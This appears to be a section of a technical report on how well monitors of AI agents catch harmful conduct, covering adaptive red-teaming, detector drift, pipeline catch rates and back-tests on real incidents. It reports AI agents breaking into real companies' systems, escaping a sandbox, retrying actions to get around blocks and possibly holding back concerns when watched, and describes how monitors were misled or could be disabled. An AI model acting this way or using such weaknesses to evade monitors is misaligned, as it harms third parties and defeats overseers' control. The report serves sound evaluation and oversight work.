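Evaluators should check whether each attack would have done harm, including the attacks the monitor flagged. Suppose the monitor misses 60 of 200 attacks, an apparent miss rate of 30%. The evaluators find that 24 of the 60 missed attacks would have done no harm, while all 140 flagged attacks would have been harmful. The miss rate among harmful attacks is therefore 36 out of 176, or about 20%.

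#### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators who decide when to stop by looking at the results can bias the reported miss rate in either direction. A developer who wants a good score can end the search while the miss rate is still low, and a red team that wants a striking result can keep going and report only the round with the highest miss rate. If a red team runs 20 rounds of 200 independent attacks each, and the true miss rate is 5% in every round, the highest measured miss rate will average about 8%.

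The remedy is to fix a stopping rule before the test. For example, the team might stop when doubling the number of verdicts raises the miss rate by less than two percentage points, or after 300 hours of work, whichever comes first. If the 300 hours run out first, the team should report that the miss rate was still rising. To avoid the winner's curse, the team should then use its chosen method to make fresh attacks for the final measurement.

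Even a test that meets all of these conditions can miss a weakness. Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and a defence could pass every item and still be useless. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that the checklist relies mainly on human experience, which leaves doubt about whether the results reflect a classifier's true robustness.

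### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a defence can be beaten, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed search shows only that these attackers, with these methods, didn't find a way through. They may have made a mistake, which is hard to notice because a faulty attack can produce the same result as a sound attack on a strong defence.

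When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack for the detector that used randomness, it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Instead, they worked out why the attack had failed and revised it, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

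How much a failed search should reassure developers depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that they think there is an 80% chance that their monitor has a serious blind spot, and that their red team would find such a blind spot half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that there is one falls only to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67%

If the team would have found it 95% of the time, the chance falls to 17%. Both teams would report that they found nothing.

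Developers can roughly gauge a red team's skill by giving it a monitor with a known weakness. Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest checking new attacks by trying them on defences that are known to be weak or deliberately broken. A developer could, for example, instruct one copy of a monitor to ignore a certain kind of harm and see whether the red team notices. If the team misses this weakness, its failure to find problems in the real monitor is little evidence that the monitor works well. Even a team that finds it may miss real blind spots, which are often harder to find than planted ones.

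A failed search for attacks is also much better evidence that a defence works when it is done by an independent team with experience of breaking similar defences than when it is done by the designers. Designers know their own defence best, but they have spent months trying to make it work and may stop looking too soon. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers. They beat them using only known techniques, so the designers could have found the same weaknesses.

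Ordinary testing can't replace a search for failures, even a weak one. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure, but an attacker looking for one might find it quickly.

### How often would a real agent find these misses?

An adaptive test can prove that a monitor misses certain attacks, but not that a real agent would ever attempt them. Suppose that a red team finds attacks that the monitor in the running example misses 60% of the time. Let r be the share of harmful transcripts in use that resemble those attacks, and assume that the rest resemble the recorded set. The monitor's overall miss rate is then

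M = (1 − r) × 5% + r × 60%

If r is 1%, the monitor misses about 5.6% of harmful transcripts, and if r is 50%, it misses 32.5%. The test gives the 60% figure but doesn't estimate r. Files that an agent deletes by mistake don't add to r, but r could be close to 1 if the agent has learned about the monitor and tries to evade it.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attackers to be of very limited use and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding out how a classifier does in the worst case, but the 5% figure is still useful for harm that agents don't try to hide.

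The record on published defences may also make defences in general look worse than they are. Researchers have an incentive to pick defences they expect to break, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. This concern applies least to Athalye and colleagues, who examined nearly every eligible paper from one conference and reported the two defences that held. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, but published results for every one they initially selected. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve that covered a wide range of techniques, which isn't a random sample either. The four studies are therefore much better evidence that designers' own tests were too weak than of what share of all defences would fail.

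It is also unclear how well the numbers apply to monitors. Someone attacking an image classifier can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount and calculate the effect of each change. An agent trying to evade a monitor has to choose actions that still accomplish something harmful, and small changes in wording can affect a language model unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues say that this makes automated attacks on language models slow and expensive, and that skilled people routinely do better. Weaknesses are therefore harder to find in monitors than in image classifiers, but a failed automated search is also weaker evidence that a monitor is robust.

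## Detectors in use and what real incidents showed

Records of detectors in use give some idea of which attacks people attempt. Email providers, antivirus companies and network administrators have faced real opponents for decades. AI developers have much less experience, but in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have flagged the incidents.

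### How spam techniques died out or survived

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, runs hundreds of small tests on each message. Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, applied 495 of these tests to about three years of spam and tracked the share of each month's messages that matched each one. Matches for 236 tests (48%) fell to zero or close to it, which Pu and Webb called extinction. For 64 tests (13%), the share held steady until the end. The other 195 (39%) fluctuated or mixed the two patterns. Irwin and Friedman report these results in *Spam Construction Trends* and repeat the study on other data.

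A filter scored on spam from all three years would therefore get credit for catching tricks that spammers had already given up. That credit can hide a weakness even if no new tricks appear. In the running example, the monitor misses none of types 1 to 8, 10% of type 9 and 40% of type 10. If attackers stopped using types 1 to 5 and spread themselves evenly over the other five, the detection rate would drop from 95% to 90%, even though the recorded set included all five.

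The steady 13% shows that real attackers don't always adapt. SpamAssassin's code is public, so spammers could have looked up which tricks it recognised and stopped using them. Some didn't, perhaps because sending spam is cheap and many recipients use other filters. Dropping one trick might also have achieved little, because the average spam email in the messages that Irwin and Friedman collected matched about nine tests.

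Irwin and Friedman's study used 169,274 spam emails from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of techniques as extinct, 31% as steady and 18% as fluctuating. They warn against reading much into the differences from Pu and Webb's original study, because they had less than a tenth as many messages per month and had to invent their own definitions when Pu and Webb hadn't published theirs. Under these definitions, a test that never matched anything also counts as extinct, so the 51% probably overstates how many techniques died out.

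The filter was changing too. One version of SpamAssassin had 795 tests, and only 383 of them remained in the next version that Irwin and Friedman examined. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, analysed 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013 and describes an arms race between spammers and filter developers. But the counts of extinct techniques don't show how much of the change was a response to filters, because a trick can also disappear when the program that produced it goes out of use. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers would have to compare these techniques with others that no filter was looking for, and SpamAssassin's tests can't identify those.

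### Malware detectors scored in time order

New malware keeps appearing, so a malware detector in use always has to judge programs that are newer than its training data. But cross-validation shuffles old and new programs together, so the detector trains on some malware from the same period as the test programs, or even later. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this inflates the detector's measured performance.

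They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malware, which matches their estimate of the real-world share. They tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on shuffled data and in time order. For the time-ordered test, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

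| | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| In time order | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, both detectors did far worse when they were trained on older programs and tested on newer ones than when the programs were shuffled. One reason is that malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training data, and a detector that has seen one member can often recognise the rest. In use, a detector must also classify programs from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

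The columns with 90% malware seem to show that the problem has almost gone away, but this is an effect of the measure. If 90% of apps are malware, a program that flags every app has a detection rate of 100% and is right 90% of the time, so its F1 is

2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.95

DREBIN's 0.94 is slightly below the F1 that flagging everything would achieve, and MaMaDroid's 0.96 is slightly above it. With 10% malware, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.18. F1 could likewise hide a monitor's decline on a recorded set made up mostly of attacks.

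In another flawed test, the harmless apps and the malware came from different periods. MaMaDroid scored 0.65, twice its score in the realistic test. Pendlebury and colleagues explain that a detector can learn to tell the periods apart, for example by using features of Android that didn't exist when the malware was written. Artefacts in synthetic transcripts can raise a monitor's score in much the same way. So could a recorded set with attacks from last year's agents and harmless transcripts from this year's.

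The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 may be partly due to less training data rather than age. Ten-fold cross-validation trains the detector on nine tenths of three years' data, while the test in time order trains it on one year's. On the other hand, the test may miss some of the worst failures. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that every antivirus program missed therefore counted as harmless, and a detector that caught it would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

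Retraining a detector on newer data doesn't fully solve the problem. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time. Labels for new apps are also unreliable at first because antivirus programs' verdicts take about a year to settle, so developers have to measure a detector's current performance with labels that may still change.

The same rule applies to recorded sets of transcripts. Developers should settle the monitor's instructions and threshold using transcripts up to a certain date, then test it only on later ones, preferably from newer agents. If they shuffled the transcripts before splitting them, they could tune the monitor on conduct that should appear only in the test.

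### Separating adaptation from ordinary change

The malware results don't separate deliberate evasion from other changes in the apps. Some malware authors probably changed their programs to get past detectors, but others wrote new programs for new versions of Android. Harmless apps changed too. Statisticians call any such change in the data *concept drift*, whether or not an opponent causes it.

Developers could estimate the effect of adaptation by keeping a second detector secret. Suppose that a public detector and a secret one both catch 95% of attacks at first. A year later the public one catches 70% of new attacks and the secret one 85%. Both have lost detection because the attacks are newer, but attackers could respond directly only to the public one. The estimated effect of adapting to that detector is

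(95 − 70) − (95 − 85) = 15 percentage points

Some of the other 10 points would also be due to adaptation. Earlier experiments found that attacks designed against one detector often get past another, so adaptation would weaken the secret detector too. The 15-point estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, if the two detectors would have declined at the same rate without adaptation. The comparison works only while the second detector stays secret and the developer doesn't act on its flags in ways attackers can observe.

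If a monitor's performance drops because agents now use different tools, adding recent transcripts to its tests will reveal most of the problem. If it drops because attackers know what the monitor misses, new recorded attacks will soon be out of date too, so the developer also needs red teams that can adapt to the current monitor.

Network intrusion detection shows that a detector can disappoint in use even when no one tries to evade it. Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examined why network operators made little use of machine-learning detectors that had done well on fixed datasets. Evasion is one of the difficulties it lists, but most of the others would exist anyway. Mistakes can have serious consequences. Network traffic is so varied that harmless traffic often looks unusual, and good test data are hard to get. There is also a *semantic gap* between what a detector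 reports and what an operator needs to know. An operator alerted to unusual traffic still has to work out whether it is an attack.

Monitors of AI agents have a similar gap. An agent that reads a file of passwords may be stealing them or doing what the user asked, and a reviewer needs more than a suspicion score to tell the difference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags from the automated monitors that check the company's training tasks for faults, such as rewards that a model can earn by cheating. The faulty tasks then stayed in training longer than they should have. A test that only scored the monitors would have counted those faults as caught.

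### Back-testing monitors on real incidents

*Back-testing* means running a monitor over the transcripts of real incidents to see whether it would have flagged them. Anthropic back-tested several monitors on three of its four incidents. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. The agent had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The agent was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

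In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded users' data and deleted records. In a third, an internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth, which Anthropic found later and didn't include in the back-tests, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

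Anthropic tested monitors built for different jobs. Its *cyber classifiers* stop users from getting help with hacking. The *auto-mode classifier* in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user wanted. The *offline monitor* uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless conduct, and a filter that checks what the model flags.

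| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, shown only the agent's actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |

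The cyber classifiers look best in the table, but they were responding more to the exercise than to the incident. When Anthropic also gave them the instructions, they raised a flag within the first 7,000 tokens, long before anything went wrong. An agent that did the same exercise correctly would presumably have triggered them too. Anthropic doesn't use the cyber classifiers or the auto-mode classifier in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. For these tests, the back-test therefore gives a detection rate without the false positive rate needed to interpret it.

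The percentages are also rates per action, but a developer needs to know whether the monitor would have caught the incident. The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions, so even a rate of 1% means about 19 flags. Anthropic nevertheless thinks its offline monitor would probably have missed the incident. A few flags in such a long run are weak evidence of a real problem. If a monitor wrongly flagged just one harmless action in a thousand, with independent errors, 85% of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one false alarm.

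When a monitor blocks actions, the outcome depends on what happens after a block. The auto-mode classifier asks the user for approval if it blocks three actions in a row. If blocks were independent, it would block any given sequence of three actions 29% of the time at Mythos 5's rate and 17% of the time at Opus 4.7's, so the user would soon get a warning. If it blocked 7% of actions, it would block all three just 0.03% of the time. At that rate, the chance of blocking three in a row at some point in 1,200 actions, roughly the length of the research model's run before it stopped, would be about one in three. Blocks usually come in clusters, which would make a warning more likely, but the attack could still have made considerable progress before the user got one.

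Anthropic suggests that the rate on the research model may have been low because the company had told the auto-mode classifier not to block the intended activities of hacking exercises, and this run looked unusually like one. The exception keeps the classifier from interfering with legitimate exercises, but it also means the classifier has to determine whether the target is really part of the exercise, the same judgment the agent had got wrong.

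### A monitor that believed the agent

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the agent's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. Both tests used the same transcript and monitor, so there is little doubt that the reasoning caused the failure.

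The agent had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly recognised such evidence in only three places, or about 1% of actions, and interpreted most of the rest as part of the simulation. A monitor that read each result separately might therefore have done better, but Anthropic tested only copies of the agent, not a monitor. Such a monitor could also miss harm that is visible only across several actions.

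Removing the reasoning wouldn't work in every case. The offline monitor would have caught the research model only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. Nothing in the user's messages, the actions or their results triggered a flag. Anthropic suggests that the transcript may not have contained enough other evidence of harm. A monitor without access to the reasoning could therefore have missed the research model, even if it caught Mythos 5, which the existing monitor missed.

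A developer could run the monitor both ways and review a transcript if either version flags it. That would probably have caught both agents in these two incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, the two together wrongly flag up to 2%, or 2,000 a day out of 100,000. To stay within 1,000, the developer would have to set stricter thresholds for flagging, and each version would then miss more harm.

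#### No sign of an attempt to evade oversight

Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the incidents, nor any goal beyond the assigned exercise. An agent still misled Anthropic's monitor, though as far as anyone can tell it wasn't trying to. It did something the developers hadn't prepared the monitor for, and didn't need to know about the monitor or search for its weak points.

The evidence about Mythos 5's honesty is less clear than the evidence about its goals. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask whether the agent's actions could do real harm, the model acknowledged that they could in 13% of its answers. The figure rose to 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when people will see them. Anthropic also found weak evidence that the model's internal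 state sometimes didn't match its statements. However, it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and the answers came from questions inserted into the transcript afterwards. The reasoning may have been partly for show, but nothing indicates that it was aimed at a monitor.

In the running example, this kind of failure is an eleventh attack type that isn't in the recorded set. If the monitor caught only 1% of it, and it made up a fifth of the harmful transcripts in use, the overall detection rate would fall from 95% to 76%. The rate would fall by the same amount whether an attacker chose this type because the monitor misses it or an agent produced it by accident, but an attacker who knew of the weakness could use this type every time.

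An agent with no wish to evade monitoring can also start to adapt once a monitor blocks it. Anthropic took the Mythos 5 transcript, inserted the auto-mode classifier's blocks and let the model continue. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions to get around a block, and the classifier blocked it again. The model made only simple changes, and Anthropic believes the classifier would broadly have stopped it, though Anthropic ran only a limited number of continuations. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, and the research model rarely tried to continue.

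By this report's definition, an agent that changes its actions in response to a block is an adaptive attacker, even if it is only trying to finish its task. The original transcripts contain none of this behaviour because the auto-mode classifier wasn't running when they were recorded. A back-test can count the recorded actions a monitor would have blocked, but evaluators have to rerun the agent to find out what it would have done next.

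### Monitors that came after the incidents

After these incidents, Anthropic built other monitors that reliably catch the same behavior. As Anthropic described in August 2026, it developed a classifier that looks for agents trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then built a similar one for training, with changes to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

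This monitor may well be much better than the old ones for this purpose. Unlike the offline monitor, it was designed for this problem and can stop an action in time. But its success on past incidents is weak evidence about future ones, because its developers knew what had happened when they built it. A malware detector's score on shuffled data is weak evidence for the same reason. The results for monitors with other purposes are more informative, because nobody had designed them around these incidents.

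The number of incidents is also small. Even if a monitor developed without any knowledge of the three back-tested incidents had caught all of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for similar incidents would be 63%. The four separate runs in the Opus 4.7 incident add little evidence because the model attacked the same real company in largely similar ways in each. The back-tests can show how a particular monitor fails. One transcript was enough to show that an agent's reasoning could mislead the offline monitor, but not how often this happens.

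Once developers add an incident to their test set, it becomes another recorded attack. It is valuable because it comes from real conduct and because rerunning it will show whether a later change has brought the same weakness back, but it can't show how the monitor will do on the next kind of incident. Anthropic has published one transcript, of Mythos 5, so that others can study it. Future language models may be trained on it, and a monitor that runs on one of them might recognise the incident instead of working out that something is wrong. A high score on that transcript will therefore mean less over time.

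Anthropic also recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions. Simulations like this can produce many new transcripts, which would help with the shortage of incidents.

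In a simulation, an agent is right when it claims that nothing is real, so a monitor makes no factual mistake by believing it. Believing Mythos 5 during the incident, however, was a serious factual mistake. Evaluators who want to test for the original failure have to tell the monitor to judge every action as if the systems were real, and label the transcripts by the same standard. Otherwise they may penalise a monitor for correctly noticing that it is looking at a simulation.

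### Transcripts that no monitor read in time

A detection rate applies only to transcripts that the monitor reads. Let c be the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor reads in time, D the share of those that it flags, and r the share of those flags that lead someone to stop the agent. The share of harmful runs that the developer stops is then

c × D × r

Tests on recorded transcripts measure only the monitor's detection rate, which is the share of monitored harmful runs that it flags. If a developer monitors 20% of harmful runs in time, the monitor flags 95% of those, and people act correctly on 90% of the flags, the developer stops about 17% of harmful runs. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase this to 18%, while monitoring every harmful run in time would increase it to 86%.

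In Anthropic's case, c was low where it mattered. Anthropic writes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The first safeguard, the configuration of the exercise, had failed, and there was usually no other safeguard that could stop the agent.

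OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents escaped from a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage show that monitoring didn't prevent the attack. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and only then moved to contain them.

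The attack was too large for bad luck to explain why monitoring failed to stop it. METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 700 agents took part. If a monitor had read all 700 transcripts in time, with an independent 1% chance of flagging each, the chance of no flags would have been below 0.1%. Either no monitor read the transcripts in time, or the monitor consistently missed this kind of conduct, or people didn't act on its flags quickly enough. A monitor that scored better on recorded transcripts would help only with the second problem.

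### Incidents missing from the record

Back-tests can use only incidents that someone has found, and these are probably easier to detect than the rest. No monitor alerted Anthropic to any of its four incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search left out some transcripts from agents that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and wasn't discovered until August.

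Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It selected the 9.2 million with signs of internet access and had Claude review them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Two searches can give a rough idea of how much both of them missed. If they miss incidents independently, the share of the first search's finds that reappear in the second estimates how complete the second is. With n₁ incidents found by the first search, n₂ by the second and m by both, the estimated total is

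n₁ × n₂ / m = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4

The estimate that no incidents are missing is uncertain because only three incidents turned up in both searches. The searches also weren't independent, since Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider one. Both relied on signs of internet access, so they would have missed an incident without such signs, such as an agent quietly sabotaging the code it was working on without going online.

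Anthropic also chose which of its own monitors to test and how to judge the results. It relied heavily on language models to grade its experiments, and says it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates. The comparison with and without Mythos 5's reasoning is the more reliable kind. Anthropic published a result as bad as 1%, which makes it less likely that it selected only flattering ones. Anyone can now repeat the test on the public transcript with a different monitor. The other transcripts aren't public, but METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents, will have access to them.

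## What AI developers report and what outside reviewers conclude

Few developers have past incidents on which to test their monitors, so most of their published results come from synthetic attacks. These results appear in *system cards*, which developers publish with new models, and in longer reports on risk. Outside reviewers have examined some of these reports and have also worked inside two companies to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

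### The developers' own tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used control evaluations in recent system cards, according to Griffin and colleagues. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Google DeepMind for Gemini 4 Argon in October and OpenAI for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. In these tests, an agent has an ordinary *main task*, such as tidying up a cloud configuration, and a harmful *side task*, such as weakening a security control. A red team devises a way to produce transcripts in which the agent completes the side task, ideally without the monitor flagging it. The evaluators give the monitor each transcript without the instructions to attack and count how many attacks it misses.

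These tests vary a lot in how far the attackers adapt to a monitor. OpenAI used prompted attacks for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which means evaluators gave a model instructions to attack. Evaluators can write such instructions once or revise them after seeing what a monitor flags. Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 5.5 included reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model by rewarding it for success, so its attacks can adapt much further. Because the method can change the miss rate so much, a figure from a control evaluation means little unless the developer says how it made the attacks.

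Anthropic also tests the offline monitor that reads its internal agents' transcripts, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on these tests. GovAI describes the published result as the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the monitors flag. This is a detection rate on recorded transcripts, so it has the weaknesses of any such score.

In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026), OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with reports from employees. The monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious cases.

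A monitor can flag every case that employees report and still miss many others. Suppose that agents produce 100 harmful transcripts, of which 20 are obvious and 80 subtle, and that employees report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor flags all 20 obvious transcripts and 30 of the subtle ones. It has flagged everything that employees reported, but its detection rate is only 50%. Estimating the number of missed cases from the overlap between these reports and the monitor's flags, as with Anthropic's two searches for incidents, would wrongly suggest that the monitor had found them all. Checking the monitor against employee reports is still useful, because a monitor that missed those cases would clearly be inadequate.

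### From a flagged attack to a caught one

A person may not see every transcript that the monitor flags. GovAI points out that later filters can discard transcripts flagged by Anthropic's monitors, and that Anthropic didn't report how many synthetic attacks reached human review. Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags.

Suppose that a developer monitors 90% of its agents' activity, the monitor flags 95% of the attacks it reads, 80% of those flags survive filtering, and reviewers recognise 70% of the attacks that reach them. If these steps are independent, the share of attacks that the developer catches is

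0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 48%

The published detection rate would be 95%, although more than half of all attacks would go uncaught. A better monitor would hardly help:

| Step raised to 100% | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Flagging by the monitor | 50% |
| Coverage | 53% |
| Filtering | 60% |
| Recognition by reviewers | 68% |

The steps probably aren't independent, because an attack that is hard for the monitor to detect is often hard for a person to recognise too. Suppose half of the attacks are blatant and half subtle. The monitor, the filter and the reviewers each identify every blatant attack they receive. The monitor flags 90% of the subtle attacks it sees, the filter keeps 60% of those, and the reviewers recognise 40% of what remains. The averages are still 95%, 80% and 70%, but the developer now catches 55% of attacks overall, more than if the steps were independent.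 If an attacker chooses only subtle attacks, the developer catches 19%. If the attacker can work entirely in the unmonitored 10% of activity, the developer catches none.

Developers can avoid assuming independence by sending synthetic attacks through the whole pipeline and counting how many reviewers escalate, without telling them which transcripts are tests. If reviewers escalated 48 of 100 independent attacks, the 95% interval would run from 38% to 58%. This range is wide but would be more informative than a precise detection rate for the monitor alone.

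GovAI recommends that companies publish most of the figures this calculation needs. These include the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time it takes to detect an attack. OpenAI has said that its monitor reviews transcripts within 30 minutes, but people then have to review what it flags. If that takes another four hours, an agent that needs one hour to do its damage will have finished, but the developer will still count the attack as caught.

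GovAI's remaining recommendation is to make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, because the figures on filtering and review are informative only if the two kinds of attack are alike. Doing this is much harder than providing numbers.

### METR's four questions

Griffin and colleagues quote four questions that METR proposed in October 2026 for assessing a monitoring system. Which agents does the developer monitor? Can agents break the monitors? Can agents hide attacks from the monitors? Can agents get attacks past people, even when a monitor has flagged those attacks?

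Control evaluations examine whether attacks can be hidden from monitors. Figures on coverage and human review help answer two of the other questions. The pipeline calculation leaves out the possibility that an agent breaks the monitor, which could reduce the chance of catching the agent to zero regardless of the detection rate. Evaluators can't learn much about this from recorded transcripts, because the weakness may be in the software that delivers transcripts to the monitor, so they have to examine the system itself.

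In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security (METR, 2026). He had substantial access to internal systems, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

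Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, if monitoring had a 20% chance of catching each of ten independent attacks, it would have an 89% chance of catching at least one. How reassuring this is depends on whether the developer catches one attack before another does serious harm.

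METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. Unlike a human red team, an agent often has to plan in reasoning that the monitor reads, which is a good reason to think the exercise overstated what agents of the time could do. But Rein also wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked, which conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design.

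The exercise at OpenAI also lasted three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documentation and the monitor's instructions and settings. The two employees interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers and wrote a 61-page internal report. They concentrated on how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring, and they found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

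The exercise produced a rare outside estimate of monitoring coverage. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that about 75% to 94% of one kind of internal agent traffic, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring. METR considered this range substantially uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. Replacing the 90% in the invented pipeline with 75% to 94% gives an overall catch rate of 40% to 50%. But a monitor may not have read every eligible transcript, and the share of harmful conduct that was eligible may differ from the share of traffic.

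These findings describe OpenAI's monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. They are therefore better evidence of the kinds of weakness that can remain after internal testing than of how well the system works now.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed documents without testing the monitors they describe. Its *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews differ in subject and in how much METR could see.

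For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers the part of the August report where Anthropic discusses monitoring. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reading a developer's report can expose gaps in its argument, but not a bug that the developer doesn't know about.

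METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much more access, including extensive non-public data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, so it doesn't confirm any detection rate.

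#### Conditions on outside review

Developers have some control over what reviewers publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. OpenAI's terms were stricter. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions.

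METR has been open about how such terms affect its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The companies couldn't veto the final report, but until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have left the project without the public knowing. METR also says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

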